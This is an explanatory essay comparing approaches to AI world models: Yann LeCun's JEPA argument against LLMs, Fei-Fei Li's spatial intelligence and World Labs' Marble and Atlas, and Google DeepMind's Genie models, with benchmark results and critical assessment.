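# World models and spatial intelligence: Fei-Fei Li, Google DeepMind's Genie and Yann LeCun's argument

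## What a world model is, and what Yann LeCun says language models lack

A world model is a system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Since 2024, several well-known researchers and companies have invested heavily in such systems because they think AI has to learn how the physical world looks and behaves, and that text is a poor way to learn it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the company World Labs, calls this missing ability spatial intelligence. Google DeepMind has built the Genie models, and the chipmaker Nvidia has built Cosmos. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long made the stronger argument that large language models (LLMs) will not reach human-level intelligence on their own. LLMs are the networks behind chatbots, and they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of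 text. Whether the new interest in world models is a concession to LeCun depends on exactly what he has claimed and on what people mean by "world model", which varies a good deal.

### State, observation and action

The state of a cup of coffee on a table is everything true of it, including where it stands, how heavy and how full it is, and how rough the wood is underneath. A person or robot facing the cup has only an observation, which is the light coming off the near side and perhaps some pressure at a fingertip. The far side of the cup is part of the state but not of the observation. A push is an action, and it changes the state by making the cup slide or tip. The new state produces a new observation, and the person or robot chooses what to do next.

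World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay that Li published in June, builds its definitions on this loop. Textbooks of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, have drawn the same picture for decades. Its formal name is the partially observable Markov decision process. A world model may make either of two predictions about the loop (the bar means "given"):

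- the next state, given the present state and an action: P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)
- the observation, given the state: P(oₜ | sₜ)

The first covers where the cup ends up after the push, and the second covers what it looks like from a chair at the end of the table. A system can be good at one and bad at the other. A video generator can draw a convincing sliding cup without keeping any record of its position, while a physics engine can track the position to the millimetre but produce no image.

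World Labs traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Engineers working on optimal control were planning with predictive models by the 1960s, and World Labs dates the idea's arrival in neural networks to the late 1980s and early 1990s. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, traces the later history from Richard Sutton's work of 1991 to a 2017 robot planner that predicted raw pixels. Next came David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 system, which predicted in a compressed space but learned that space by reconstructing pixels, and then recent models that neither predict nor reconstruct pixels. The argument about pixels that LeCun is now having in public has therefore been going on within the field for some years.

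In her essay, Li sorts today's systems by which part of the loop they output. A renderer outputs observations, meaning pixels for a human viewer, and is judged by how good they look. She puts Genie 3 in this group. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that a person or a program can compute with. A planner takes in an observation and a goal and outputs actions. Given the cup, a renderer draws it sliding, a simulator works out its path and whether it tips, and a planner moves the hand. World Labs ranks simulators first because both the look of a scene and the results of acting in it follow from the scene's structure.

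LeCun would remove much of that list. In *World Models* (2026), his slides for an April lecture at Brown University, he says world models should not be world simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generation systems. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model in the lecture as a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. This is the first of the two predictions above. He regards the second, the picture, as mostly a distraction. Part of the disagreement is therefore only about which systems should be called world models.

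### Three claims that come apart

In 2022 LeCun put a long position paper online, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and his talks since then have mostly elaborated it. His case contains three claims, which supporters and critics both tend to run together:

1. Predicting text will not by itself reach human-level intelligence.
2. A machine needs a learned world model with which it plans.
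3. That model should predict latent representations (compressed internal descriptions that keep some features of an input and drop others), not pixels.

A team that trains a video generator on robot data may well accept claims 1 and 2 but reject claim 3. Claim 3 could also be right and claim 1 wrong, if latent prediction turns out to be the best way to control a robot but text models reach human level without it.

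### Claim 1: text is not enough

LeCun acknowledges what LLMs can do. He begins his Brown slides by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. A ten-year-old can do that the first time they are asked. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but companies with millions of hours of driving data have not trained a car to drive as reliably by imitating people. He thinks much of what AI lacks is missing from its training data. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, notes based on LeCun's 2022 lectures, Dawid and LeCun (2023) argue that an LLM's knowledge is limited to what people have written down, and that nobody has written down all the small physical experiments that humans and animals carry out.

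LeCun's argument depends partly on his definition of intelligence as the ability to handle new tasks with little or no training. He therefore gives little weight to an LLM mastering one more exam, since enough effort can crack any particular task. The definition is reasonable, but it also makes claim 1 harder to refute, because a critic has to show that an LLM can learn something new quickly, not just that it can score well.

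The best-known support for the claim is a piece of arithmetic. LeCun has published it in more than one version; these are the figures from the April 2026 slides. A typical LLM trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) at three bytes each, which makes 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. Two million optic nerve fibres carry about one byte per second each, so:

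5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The four-year-old comes out slightly ahead. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of LeCun's comparison, in which the child had 50 times as much data as the biggest LLMs. That version assumed ten bytes per second for each nerve fibre and only 10¹³ tokens of text at two bytes each. LeCun has since cut his estimate for the nerve by a factor of ten and raised his estimate for text. In his September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, he put both at about 10¹⁴ bytes and drew the same conclusion as before. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* transcribes the keynote in Chinese.

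The main reply is that a byte of video and a byte of text are not comparable. One moment of a child's view of the kitchen is nearly identical to the next, while a sentence seldom repeats the one before it. If nine-tenths of the visual bytes are repetition, the child's total falls to about an eighth of the text total (text has some repetition too, but less). LeCun answered in *World Models* (2026), a talk at ETH Zurich in June, that redundancy is "a feature, not a bug", because a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs the parts to be related. He added that one doesn't want too much redundancy.

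He is right about that, but his answer undermines the comparison. If redundant bytes are useful for a different reason than dense ones, counting both in the same unit tells us little. The calculation shows that vision, like text, is a very large source of data, but it doesn't show that text lacks what intelligence requires. Children born blind receive almost none of those optic nerve bytes and still grow up to reason well, which is perhaps why LeCun now mentions touch alongside sight.

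Claim 1 is also narrower than it sounds. Many LLMs now train on images, audio and video as well as text, and the claim as worded would still be true if one of them reached human level. LeCun also objects to these models because he thinks cutting images into word-like tokens and predicting them works badly, but that objection belongs with claim 3. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun's newest paper, written with Randall Balestriero and posted on 29 October 2026, found that a small model with suitable training data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times larger.

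### Claim 2: planning with a world model

LeCun contrasts two ways to produce an action. A system can map the situation straight to an action, which is how he thinks LLM-based agents work. Or it can predict what several possible actions would lead to, and pick among them. Planning of the second kind goes roughly like this:

1. A perception module turns the observation into a representation of the current state.
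2. The system proposes a sequence of actions, such as three short pushes on the cup.
3. The world model predicts the state after each push in turn.
4. A cost function measures how far the final state is from the goal, and further "guardrail" costs penalise outcomes such as spilled coffee.
5. The system changes the proposed pushes to bring the total cost down, and repeats from step 3 until it has a good plan.

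In model-predictive control, a machine uses a model to predict the results of possible actions before it acts. Control engineers have used this method for decades, with equations they wrote by hand as the model. LeCun proposes that the machine learn the model from data instead.

His complaint about LLMs is that they do not search in this way. They generate one token after another (autoregressively), with a fixed amount of computation for each. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) argued that errors therefore accumulate. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time. This is the weakest argument in his case. It assumes that errors are independent, an assumption stated on the slide,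 and that a model never corrects an error. Yet models that win mathematical olympiads write long chains of reasoning that remain coherent. The formula does not appear in his April 2026 slides.

LeCun makes a more careful argument now in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He grants that some systems have an LLM write many candidate answers and a second network choose the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search and thinks the search should run in an abstract, continuous space, not over words. So the disagreement has shifted from whether LLM systems can search at all to whether searching over text is good enough. It evidently often is for proofs, but it's much less obvious that words are the right thing to search over when moving a hand toward a cup.

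Two parts of claim 2 have yet to be demonstrated. LeCun told the ETH audience that nobody can jailbreak a system of this design, because it can only minimise its cost functions, which include its guardrails. That holds only if the guardrails cover the harm and the world model predicts it correctly. A useful planner also has to work at several levels of detail at once. To get from an office in New York to Paris, a person plans to go to the airport and catch a plane, then plans how to reach the street and take a taxi, but never plans the whole trip muscle by muscle. LeCun calls this hierarchical planning and puts it at the centre of his design, but he says no one has shown how to do it with learned models.

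### Claim 3: latent representations, not pixels

Suppose a camera films a road lined with trees on a windy day. A model receives one second of video, x, and possibly an action, a, such as the driver braking, and has to predict the next second, y. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives a similar example, in which a driver must anticipate what other cars will do but doesn't need to predict the position of every leaf.

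Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. For a model G that predicts pixels, a simple loss is the squared difference between the real frames and the predicted ones:

L(pixel) = ‖y − G(x, a)‖²

A leaf might be equally likely to land on either of two pixels, each with a value of 1 if the leaf is there and 0 if it isn't. A model that commits to one pixel has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so 1 on average. A model that predicts 0.5 for both always has an error of 0.5, so blurring the leaf gives the lower average error. The same is true of every leaf, so the predicted video is blurry, as LeCun and two colleagues found when they tried this in a 2016 paper.

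His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, Enc, turns both x and y into latent representations, and a predictor, Pred, tries to get from the first to the second:

L(JEPA) = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), a))

D measures the distance between the two. The encoder is also being trained, so it can learn to give the same output whether the leaf went left or right, and then the leaf adds nothing to the loss. The car stays in the representation because its path is predictable. A pixel loss would still count errors in the leaf's position, because y is fixed and includes every leaf.

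Because the encoder is free to drop information, it could learn to give the same output for every input. Its output would then be perfectly predictable but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent this, JEPA training also needs a way to keep information in the representation, usually an extra term in the loss that rewards varied outputs. The encoder then keeps as much predictable information as it can.

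Recent AI video isn't blurry, which is an obvious objection to claim 3. LeCun answered at ETH that video generators need to produce only one plausible continuation, not represent all of them, and that most of them already predict in a compressed space and turn the result into pixels later. The answer is fair, but it narrows claim 3 quite a lot. If the generators also work with latent representations, the remaining difference is that theirs must hold enough detail to redraw the leaves, while a JEPA's can leave that detail out.

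A harder problem, which better video would not solve, is that unpredictable details can be relevant. Leaves matter to someone flying a small drone between trees, and a child who runs out from behind a parked car is both hard to predict and the most important thing in the scene. Dawid and LeCun want representations that do not depend on the task, but they also say that which details are relevant depends on the task. LeCun's design partly addresses this by giving the predictor an extra variable for whatever the past leaves open, so that the model can predict several possible futures. This helps with the child only if the encoder has kept information about the child.

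### AMI Labs

LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025. According to the encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, he argued that Meta and the other leading companies would reach a dead end by concentrating on LLMs. Fortune (2025) reported that within a month he was raising money for a Paris company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, with himself as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology firm Nabla, as chief executive. The company announced its funding in March 2026, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) gives the sum as $1.03 billion.

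AMI Labs' main goal is to "build intelligent systems that understand the real world", according to its *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026). It plans to do this with models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore the details nobody can predict. This business plan is based on claim 3, and LeCun now has a large financial interest in that claim being true. At Brown he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards human-level intelligence. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, described it as still in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

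## Fei-Fei Li's case for spatial intelligence and the work of World Labs

Like LeCun, Li thinks text is not enough, but she argues from evolution rather than from the amount of data. She has spent her career on computer vision, and her lab built ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled images that helped set off the modern boom in neural networks. By spatial intelligence she means the ability to perceive, reason about, generate and act in three-dimensional space.

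### From seeing to doing

Li (2024) began her TED talk, *With Spatial Intelligence, AI Will Understand The Real World*, 540 million years ago, when sunlight reached into the sea but no animal could see it. Trilobites then evolved the ability to sense light, and a huge variety of animals appeared in the fossil record during the Cambrian explosion. Sight was passive at first, but nervous systems evolved to interpret it and animals acted on what they understood. In Li's account, intelligence arose from this loop of seeing, understanding and acting. She showed the audience a picture of a glass, a table and a cat. People looking at it know almost at once what will happen next, and they want to reach out. "Seeing is for doing and learning," she said, and she argued that AI should therefore learn to act as well as to see and talk.

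In an op-ed that November, *Time to look beyond language models*, Li (2024) called vision-based intelligence "more fundamental" than verbal intelligence and urged a move to "large world models". She wrote that nobody teaches a child to see, and that a child's eyes take about five pictures a second, or hundreds of millions by the age of three. LeCun makes much the same point with his example of a four-year-old, and his argument is open to the same reply about repetition.

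The evolutionary argument is suggestive, but it only shows the order in which abilities evolved. Animals had to see and move before they could talk because they had no text to learn from. Language models were trained on a vast body of existing text, and they passed the bar exam before any robot could reliably clear a table. This shows that a machine can acquire a good deal of verbal ability without first learning to see and act. It also shows that verbal ability doesn't automatically bring physical skill, which is the point Li's case depends on.

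Li makes her fullest case in a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*. She calls spatial intelligence "the scaffolding upon which our cognition is built" and says that it drives reasoning on even the most abstract topics. Her examples include Eratosthenes, who worked out the size of the Earth from the angle of a shadow, and Watson and Crick, who found the structure of DNA by moving metal plates and wire around until they fitted. These are good examples of spatial reasoning leading to a discovery, but they are weak evidence that all reasoning depends on it.

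The essay sets three requirements for a world model:

1. **Generative.** It can produce simulated worlds with consistent appearance, geometry and physics. Li wants it to be able to output an explicit state of the world, and what it generates now has to fit with what it generated earlier.
2. **Multimodal.** It accepts images, video, depth maps, text, gestures or actions, and from this partial information it produces as complete a world as possible.
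3. **Interactive.** Given an action, it outputs the next state. Li thinks such models might eventually also choose the next action, if someone gives them a goal.

The third requirement matches LeCun's definition of a world model, but he rejects the first. Li admits that nobody has found a training task for world models as simple as predicting the next word. She suspects that current models do poorly on easy tasks, such as counting the different chairs in a short video, because they cut images and video into one- or two-dimensional sequences.

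### What Li does not claim

Li doesn't present spatial intelligence as a route to AGI. At a public event in September 2024, she described AGI as a North Star for science but did not think anyone could achieve it for "the holistic definition of human", according to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024). In a later podcast interview reported by TechDefused, she called AGI a marketing term and not a scientific category.

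Li told the HumanX conference that spatial intelligence is not a replacement for language models, according to People Managing People's paraphrase of her talk. In September 2026 she said that "language alone isn't sufficient for model development", which is a much weaker claim than that LLMs are a dead end. If a model trained mostly on text reached AGI next year, she could still be right about robots and 3D design, but LeCun's first claim would be wrong.

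### Are multimodal models still near chance?

Li's 2025 essay rests on the testable claim that the best multimodal LLMs, which take images and video as well as text, "rarely perform better than chance" at estimating distance, orientation and size.

The obvious test is VSI-Bench, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Thinking in Space*. It has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes, filmed from the viewpoint of someone in the room, according to *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). *Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts* (2026) lists its eight tasks: counting objects, judging absolute distance, object size and room size, comparing distances, giving directions from one object to another, planning a route, and recalling the order in which objects appeared. Four tasks are multiple choice. The other four require a number, and an answer earns 0.1 points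 for each of ten error limits it meets, ranging from 50% down to 5%. An answer of 4.9 metres when the correct one is 4 metres is 22.5% off, so it meets six of the limits and scores 0.6.

*On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) gives scores for several general models up to mid-2025. The bottom row of the table comes from the original VSI-Bench paper and shows the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer to each kind of question.

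| | Average | Absolute distance | Object size | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 5.3 | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.4 | 30.9 | 64.1 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 49.1 | 36.6 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.7 | 35.6 | 71.3 | 42.4 |
| Always the commonest answer | 34.0 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 47.9 |

When Li wrote, her claim roughly held for distance and direction but not for size. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored barely higher on distance than they would have by always giving the most common answer. They did no better than that on direction, but far better on size. People averaged about 79 on a sample of the questions. They were nearly perfect on direction but scored only about 47 on absolute distance, because most people are also poor at judging distances in metres.

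The premise is now out of date. In October 2026, *Render to Reason* (2026) reported an average of 75.3, and *DK-VLM* (2026) reported 74.3 with a small model of eight billion parameters. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) had reached 73.0 the month before with a base model half that size. The method in *Render to Reason* is relevant to Li's case because it also trains a vision-language model to predict what a scene would contain from a viewpoint it hasn't seen. Its biggest leads over a rival model, Cambrian-P, were on absolute distance, relative direction and relative distance. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra training caused the lead. The result does fit Li's view of what language models have been missing, but it also fits the view that the missing part can be added to a language model.

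These scores probably overstate the models' spatial ability, because the models had specialised training for questions of this kind. They score lower on ReVSI, a newer benchmark with manually refined annotations. The *Render to Reason* model gets 54.5 there, about 21 points less than on VSI-Bench, and DK-VLM gets 58.3. Some of the drop may come from harder questions, and some from the models having learned the quirks of the older test.

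General models still have trouble reasoning from another viewpoint. *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026) tested models on a broad set of spatial tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored 61.0 overall, compared with 87.8 for people. On questions that require taking another perspective, the best model of any kind trailed people by 51 points. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that by September a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached human performance on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, with a score of 96.0. Li's phrase "rarely better than chance" is therefore wrong today. Her milder remark in the same essay, that AI's spatial abilities are "far from human level", was still fair for perspective-taking in mid-2026, but it may not stay fair for long because general models are improving quickly.

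### The company

Li founded World Labs in early 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. The company announced $230 million in funding that September. Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures led the round, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. In February 2026 the company raised another $1 billion from investors including the rival chipmakers AMD and Nvidia (World Labs, 2026), and in July it bought SceniX, a robotics and simulation company.

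AMD then agreed in September to buy World Labs itself for $8.2 billion in stock (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*). The sale closed in November. Li is now AMD's chief scientist, and her team will keep building models while also advising on future chips (Evertiq, 2026, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*). The price is some evidence that AMD expects its customers to run a lot of world models, but little evidence of how well the models understand space.

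### How Marble and Atlas work

Marble, the company's first product, opened to the public in November 2025. A user gives it text, an image, a video or a rough spatial sketch, and it returns a 3D scene to walk around in. It stores the scene as Gaussian splats, which are small coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Each splat has a position, a shape, a colour c and an opacity α between 0 and 1. To draw the scene from a given camera, software finds the splats that cover each pixel, sorts them from nearest to farthest and blends them:

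pixel colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

If the nearest splat has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour. The next splat, with an opacity of 0.5, supplies half of the remaining 40%, and so on. The splats stay where they are, so a visitor who turns away and back sees the same room.

Splats have no solid surface, though, so a simulated ball would fall through a table made of them. Marble therefore also outputs a collision mesh, a simplified shell that marks where objects begin and end, as *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* explains. A physics engine can use the shell to detect when two objects touch. The shell doesn't specify how heavy a cup is or how slippery the table is, so someone has to supply those values before the engine can predict what a push will do.

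World Labs has also tried working without an explicit 3D scene. The model described in *RTFM* (2025) generates video live, on a single Nvidia H100 chip, as the user moves. Its memory consists of earlier frames, each tied to a place in space.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), announced in September, extends this idea. Each input image comes with a camera pose, which records the camera's position and direction. The company calls the set of posed images a spatial context. When the user requests a view from a new pose, Atlas starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has an image that fits the context. It can then use that image to help generate the next view. The noise removal comes from image generators and the one-at-a-time order comes from LLMs, so Li's newest model is partly based on LLM technology.

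In one of the company's examples, Atlas produced an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden. The garden was accurate, but Atlas made up everything around it. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house. Atlas can also estimate depth, the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. Depth and camera pose give each pixel a position in space, and Atlas can turn the resulting cloud of points into splats.

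World Labs tested Atlas in two ways, and the second test is much more convincing. In the first, human raters judged which model better followed a requested camera path, and they chose Atlas over five video generators between 75% and 94% of the time. But Atlas received the path as exact coordinates while the others got a description in words, so the result partly measures the input format. The company acknowledges that better prompts might have helped the other models. In the second test, Atlas and five specialised models had to locate the 3D point behind each pixel from the same images and camera poses. Atlas had an average error of about 2.5% across seven datasets, against 2.9% for the best specialist, and came first outright on six of them. The lead is small, but Atlas also does many things the specialists can't.

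Atlas is strong on the first two of Li's three requirements and only partly meets the third. Its inputs are text, images, camera poses and depth maps. A user can move the camera and see what changes, but none of those inputs is a physical action on an object, such as pushing a cup. For robots that handle objects, World Labs says only that Atlas "aids" in building a simulation.

### Why World Labs puts simulation first

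In the company's terms, Marble and Atlas are attempts to move from renderer to simulator, which World Labs calls the linchpin of the field. Renderers are ahead commercially, but their makers train them to produce plausible images, which are not a sound basis for designing a building or training a robot. Planners are less advanced, and most robot demonstrations take place in tidy laboratories with few objects and short tasks. A good simulator would give renderers accurate structure to draw from and robots somewhere to practise.

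Simulators are also the hardest of the three to build. Three-dimensional data that includes materials and physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than video, and Li told the HumanX audience that robot data is scarcer still. Generated geometry can look right but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other, which makes the resulting physics nonsensical.

There is also a serious case against the linchpin argument, and some of the evidence comes from World Labs itself. The company notes that several robotics groups have further trained video generators to predict actions along with images. If that works well, a robot may not need an explicit simulator. World Labs takes this work as a sign that renderers, simulators and planners are merging, but it could equally be a sign that the simulator is optional.

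### Training robots in reconstructed scenes

The best evidence for simulation so far is in World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), published a week after the SceniX purchase. The method goes from reality to simulation and back:

1. The team records a robot, its sensors, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and rebuilds all of this as a simulation.
2. It plays the same sequence of movements in the simulation and on the real robot, with no corrections along the way, and compares how the objects respond.
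3. It varies the simulation thousands of times, changing the lighting, clutter, object positions, physics and camera angle.
4. A policy, the network that turns what the robot senses into movements, trains in these variations. The team looks for conditions in which it fails and generates more of them.
5. The finished policy runs on the real robot.

Robots performed five tasks for an hour each without human intervention. One robot routed a power cord around a refrigerator, another plugged and unplugged cables, and a third moved test tubes into tight spaces. A fourth picked single markers out of clutter and, in a separate run, single pencils. A two-armed robot packed boxes. Cables are a good test because simple physics models capture their bending badly, and simulation errors usually appear first with cables.

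World Labs says the policies used "zero real-world training data". This is true of the policies, but the simulations came from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations, so each new task still needs some work in the real world. Handling a cable for an hour without help is impressive, but the company doesn't say how many runs it attempted or how many test tubes the robot moved in that hour. Each policy covered a single task, and none of this shows that a robot can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

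The second half of the work may matter more to robotics companies, because testing a policy on hardware is slow. World Labs asked whether a simulation could predict which version of a policy would do best on a real robot. The task was to pass a cube from one robot arm to the other. Each version got 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, half of them with the cube in positions outside the range used for training. Versions that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and they tended to fail in the same places in both.

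The weak point is the small number of real trials. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the success rate over n trials is √(0.25/n), or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 simulated trials and 7 points for 50 real ones. Two versions that differ by 10 points on the real robot could easily swap places if the team ran the test again. The simulation can therefore weed out poor versions before anyone tries them on hardware, which is the main use World Labs proposes. Showing that it can pick the best of several good versions would take many more hours of testing on the real robot.

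## Why Google DeepMind and Nvidia build simulated worlds

World Labs trained its robots in simulations it rebuilt from recordings of each task. Google DeepMind and Nvidia want to make this less laborious by training a model on a large amount of video and having it generate the practice environment. Nvidia aims to produce data for robots and cars. DeepMind has a broader aim because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks AGI has to understand the physical world.

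### Hassabis on language, scale and the physical world

Hassabis gives language models more credit than LeCun does. On DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he said they had learned more about the world from text than he had expected. But he thought they still lacked much of the knowledge of how things move and work mechanically, which is hard to put into words and people seldom write down. A robot needs that knowledge, and so does an assistant that sees through someone's glasses and helps them around the house.

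Demis Hassabis has consistently said that AGI will probably require both scaling (training larger models on more data) and new ideas. In February 2024 he told Wired that it would probably take several more innovations as well as the maximum possible scale. In December 2025 he told an Axios conference that scaled-up versions of current systems would at least be a key component of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs were necessary. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026 he said current systems fell short in three areas: continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. His position is sensible but hard to prove wrong, since it allows for AGI with or without a new idea.

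Hassabis wants world models to become part of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, rather than replace it. In April 2025 he said Google would eventually combine Gemini with its video generator, Veo, to improve Gemini's understanding of the physical world. A month later he wrote that Google was working to turn Gemini into a world model that could make plans and imagine new experiences.

DeepMind's announcements of the Genie models emphasise a different reason for building world models, which is to train AI agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, call world models a stepping stone to AGI because agents could practise in an "unlimited curriculum" of detailed simulated worlds. DeepMind has trained agents in games since its early work on Atari, but people have to build each game, and there are too few varied games to train a general agent. Fruchter said Genie 3's "real unlock"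 would be in training agents for general-purpose tasks, according to Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*.

Either reason could hold without the other. An agent built on a language model could train in Genie's worlds and then work without them, just as a pilot trains in a flight simulator and then flies without it. And an AI might need a good internal model of physics without ever needing to generate images, as LeCun believes.

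### How the first Genie learned what a button does

A video of someone playing a platform game shows the character jump, but it doesn't show which button the player pressed. Most video on the internet lacks this information. The first Genie, which Jake Bruce and colleagues described in a February 2024 paper, works out the actions for itself with a latent action model:

1. An encoder looks at the frames so far and also at the next frame, and picks one of eight codes.
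2. A decoder gets the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, and tries to reproduce the next frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's error.

With x for a frame and ã for the code, this is:

ãₜ = Enc(x₁, …, xₜ, xₜ₊₁), where ãₜ is one of eight codes

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Dec(x₁, …, xₜ, ãₜ)

A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The encoder does best by passing on whatever matters most and can't be guessed from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is usually whether the player moved left, moved right or jumped. A separate network then learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. When a person plays, they choose the code, so Genie no longer needs the encoder. Players aren't told what each code does, but they soon learn because its meaning stays much the same from one game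 to another.

Bruce and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter model on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. They also tested whether the inferred actions could help an agent play the game CoinRun. The latent action model labelled videos of expert play, and the agent was trained to imitate those labels. With as few as 200 examples with real button presses to show which label matched which button, the agent did as well as one trained on the true actions throughout. This is good evidence that unlabelled video contains usable information about action, at least in a simple game with few buttons.

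### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Genie 2 moved to three dimensions. It starts from a single image and responds to a keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Genie 2* as an autoregressive latent diffusion model. An autoencoder compresses each video frame into a latent representation. A transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, takes the past latent frames and the player's latest action and generates the next latent frame by removing noise. A decoder turns the result into a picture, and the process repeats for the next frame.

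A model like this can learn to ignore the player, because the past frames alone often make a good guess possible. DeepMind counters this with classifier-free guidance. In the standard version, the model makes one prediction with the action, c, and one without it, u, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = u + w(c − u), with w greater than 1

As a rough illustration, suppose the character would drift one pixel left anyway, and two pixels if the player presses left. With w = 2, it moves three pixels. This makes the controls more responsive, but the size of the response then depends partly on a setting that someone chose, which matters if the goal is accurate physics.

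Genie 3 was the first in the series to run in real time at 720p, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather or a new character. Genie 4, released in October 2026, adds sound and relies more on Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni bases the simulation on how real things look and behave, while other Gemini models help keep it coherent. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a prompt into steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it and changes the steps if the user intervenes. Hassabis's plan to join Gemini with world models is therefore under way, though here Gemini is helping Genie more than Genie is helping Gemini.

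| | Resolution | Speed | Length of interaction | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 (February 2024) | 160 × 90 pixels | About 1 frame a second | No fixed figure | 16 frames |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | 360p | Real time only in a lower-quality version | Mostly 10–20 seconds, at most a minute | Can redraw things that have left the view |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 720p | 24 frames a second | A few minutes | About a minute |
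| Genie 4 (October 2026) | 720p | 24 frames a second | About a minute | No fixed figure; details drift over time |

Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* gives the figure for Genie 2's resolution. Reports differ on how long Genie 4 can run. DeepMind's page gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction, while Gangwar reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), developers can run a session for up to 120 seconds, but Google tells them that the first 45 to 90 are the most coherent. Genie 4 looks and sounds better than Genie 3 but doesn't run longer, since Genie 3 now runs for three minutes in Project Genie, Google's public app.

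DeepMind lists several other limits. Objects can change or disappear, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around a lot. Genie 4 has trouble simulating interactions between several independent characters, can't reproduce real places exactly and often garbles text that the prompt didn't supply. The sound isn't always accurate.

### The chair that the user walks past

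A user exploring a house generated by Genie 3 might pass a green chair with a torn seat, spend 45 seconds in the kitchen and come back. Genie 3 produces 1,080 frames in that time. It has no separate record of the chair's appearance or position, so it has to redraw the chair, probably from a different angle, using what it can recover from the frames in which the chair appeared. If the user stays away for three minutes, the chair is outside the one-minute memory that DeepMind describes, and Genie may draw a different chair or none. World Labs' Marble stores the chair as part of a 3D scene, so it is still there however long the user is away.

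World Labs criticises Genie 3 as only a renderer, with no explicit 3D structure beneath its images, so a chair can look plausible each time it appears without being the same chair. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives a similar example of a castle that has gained a tower by the time the visitor returns. A film-maker might accept such a change, but the designer of a lasting game world couldn't.

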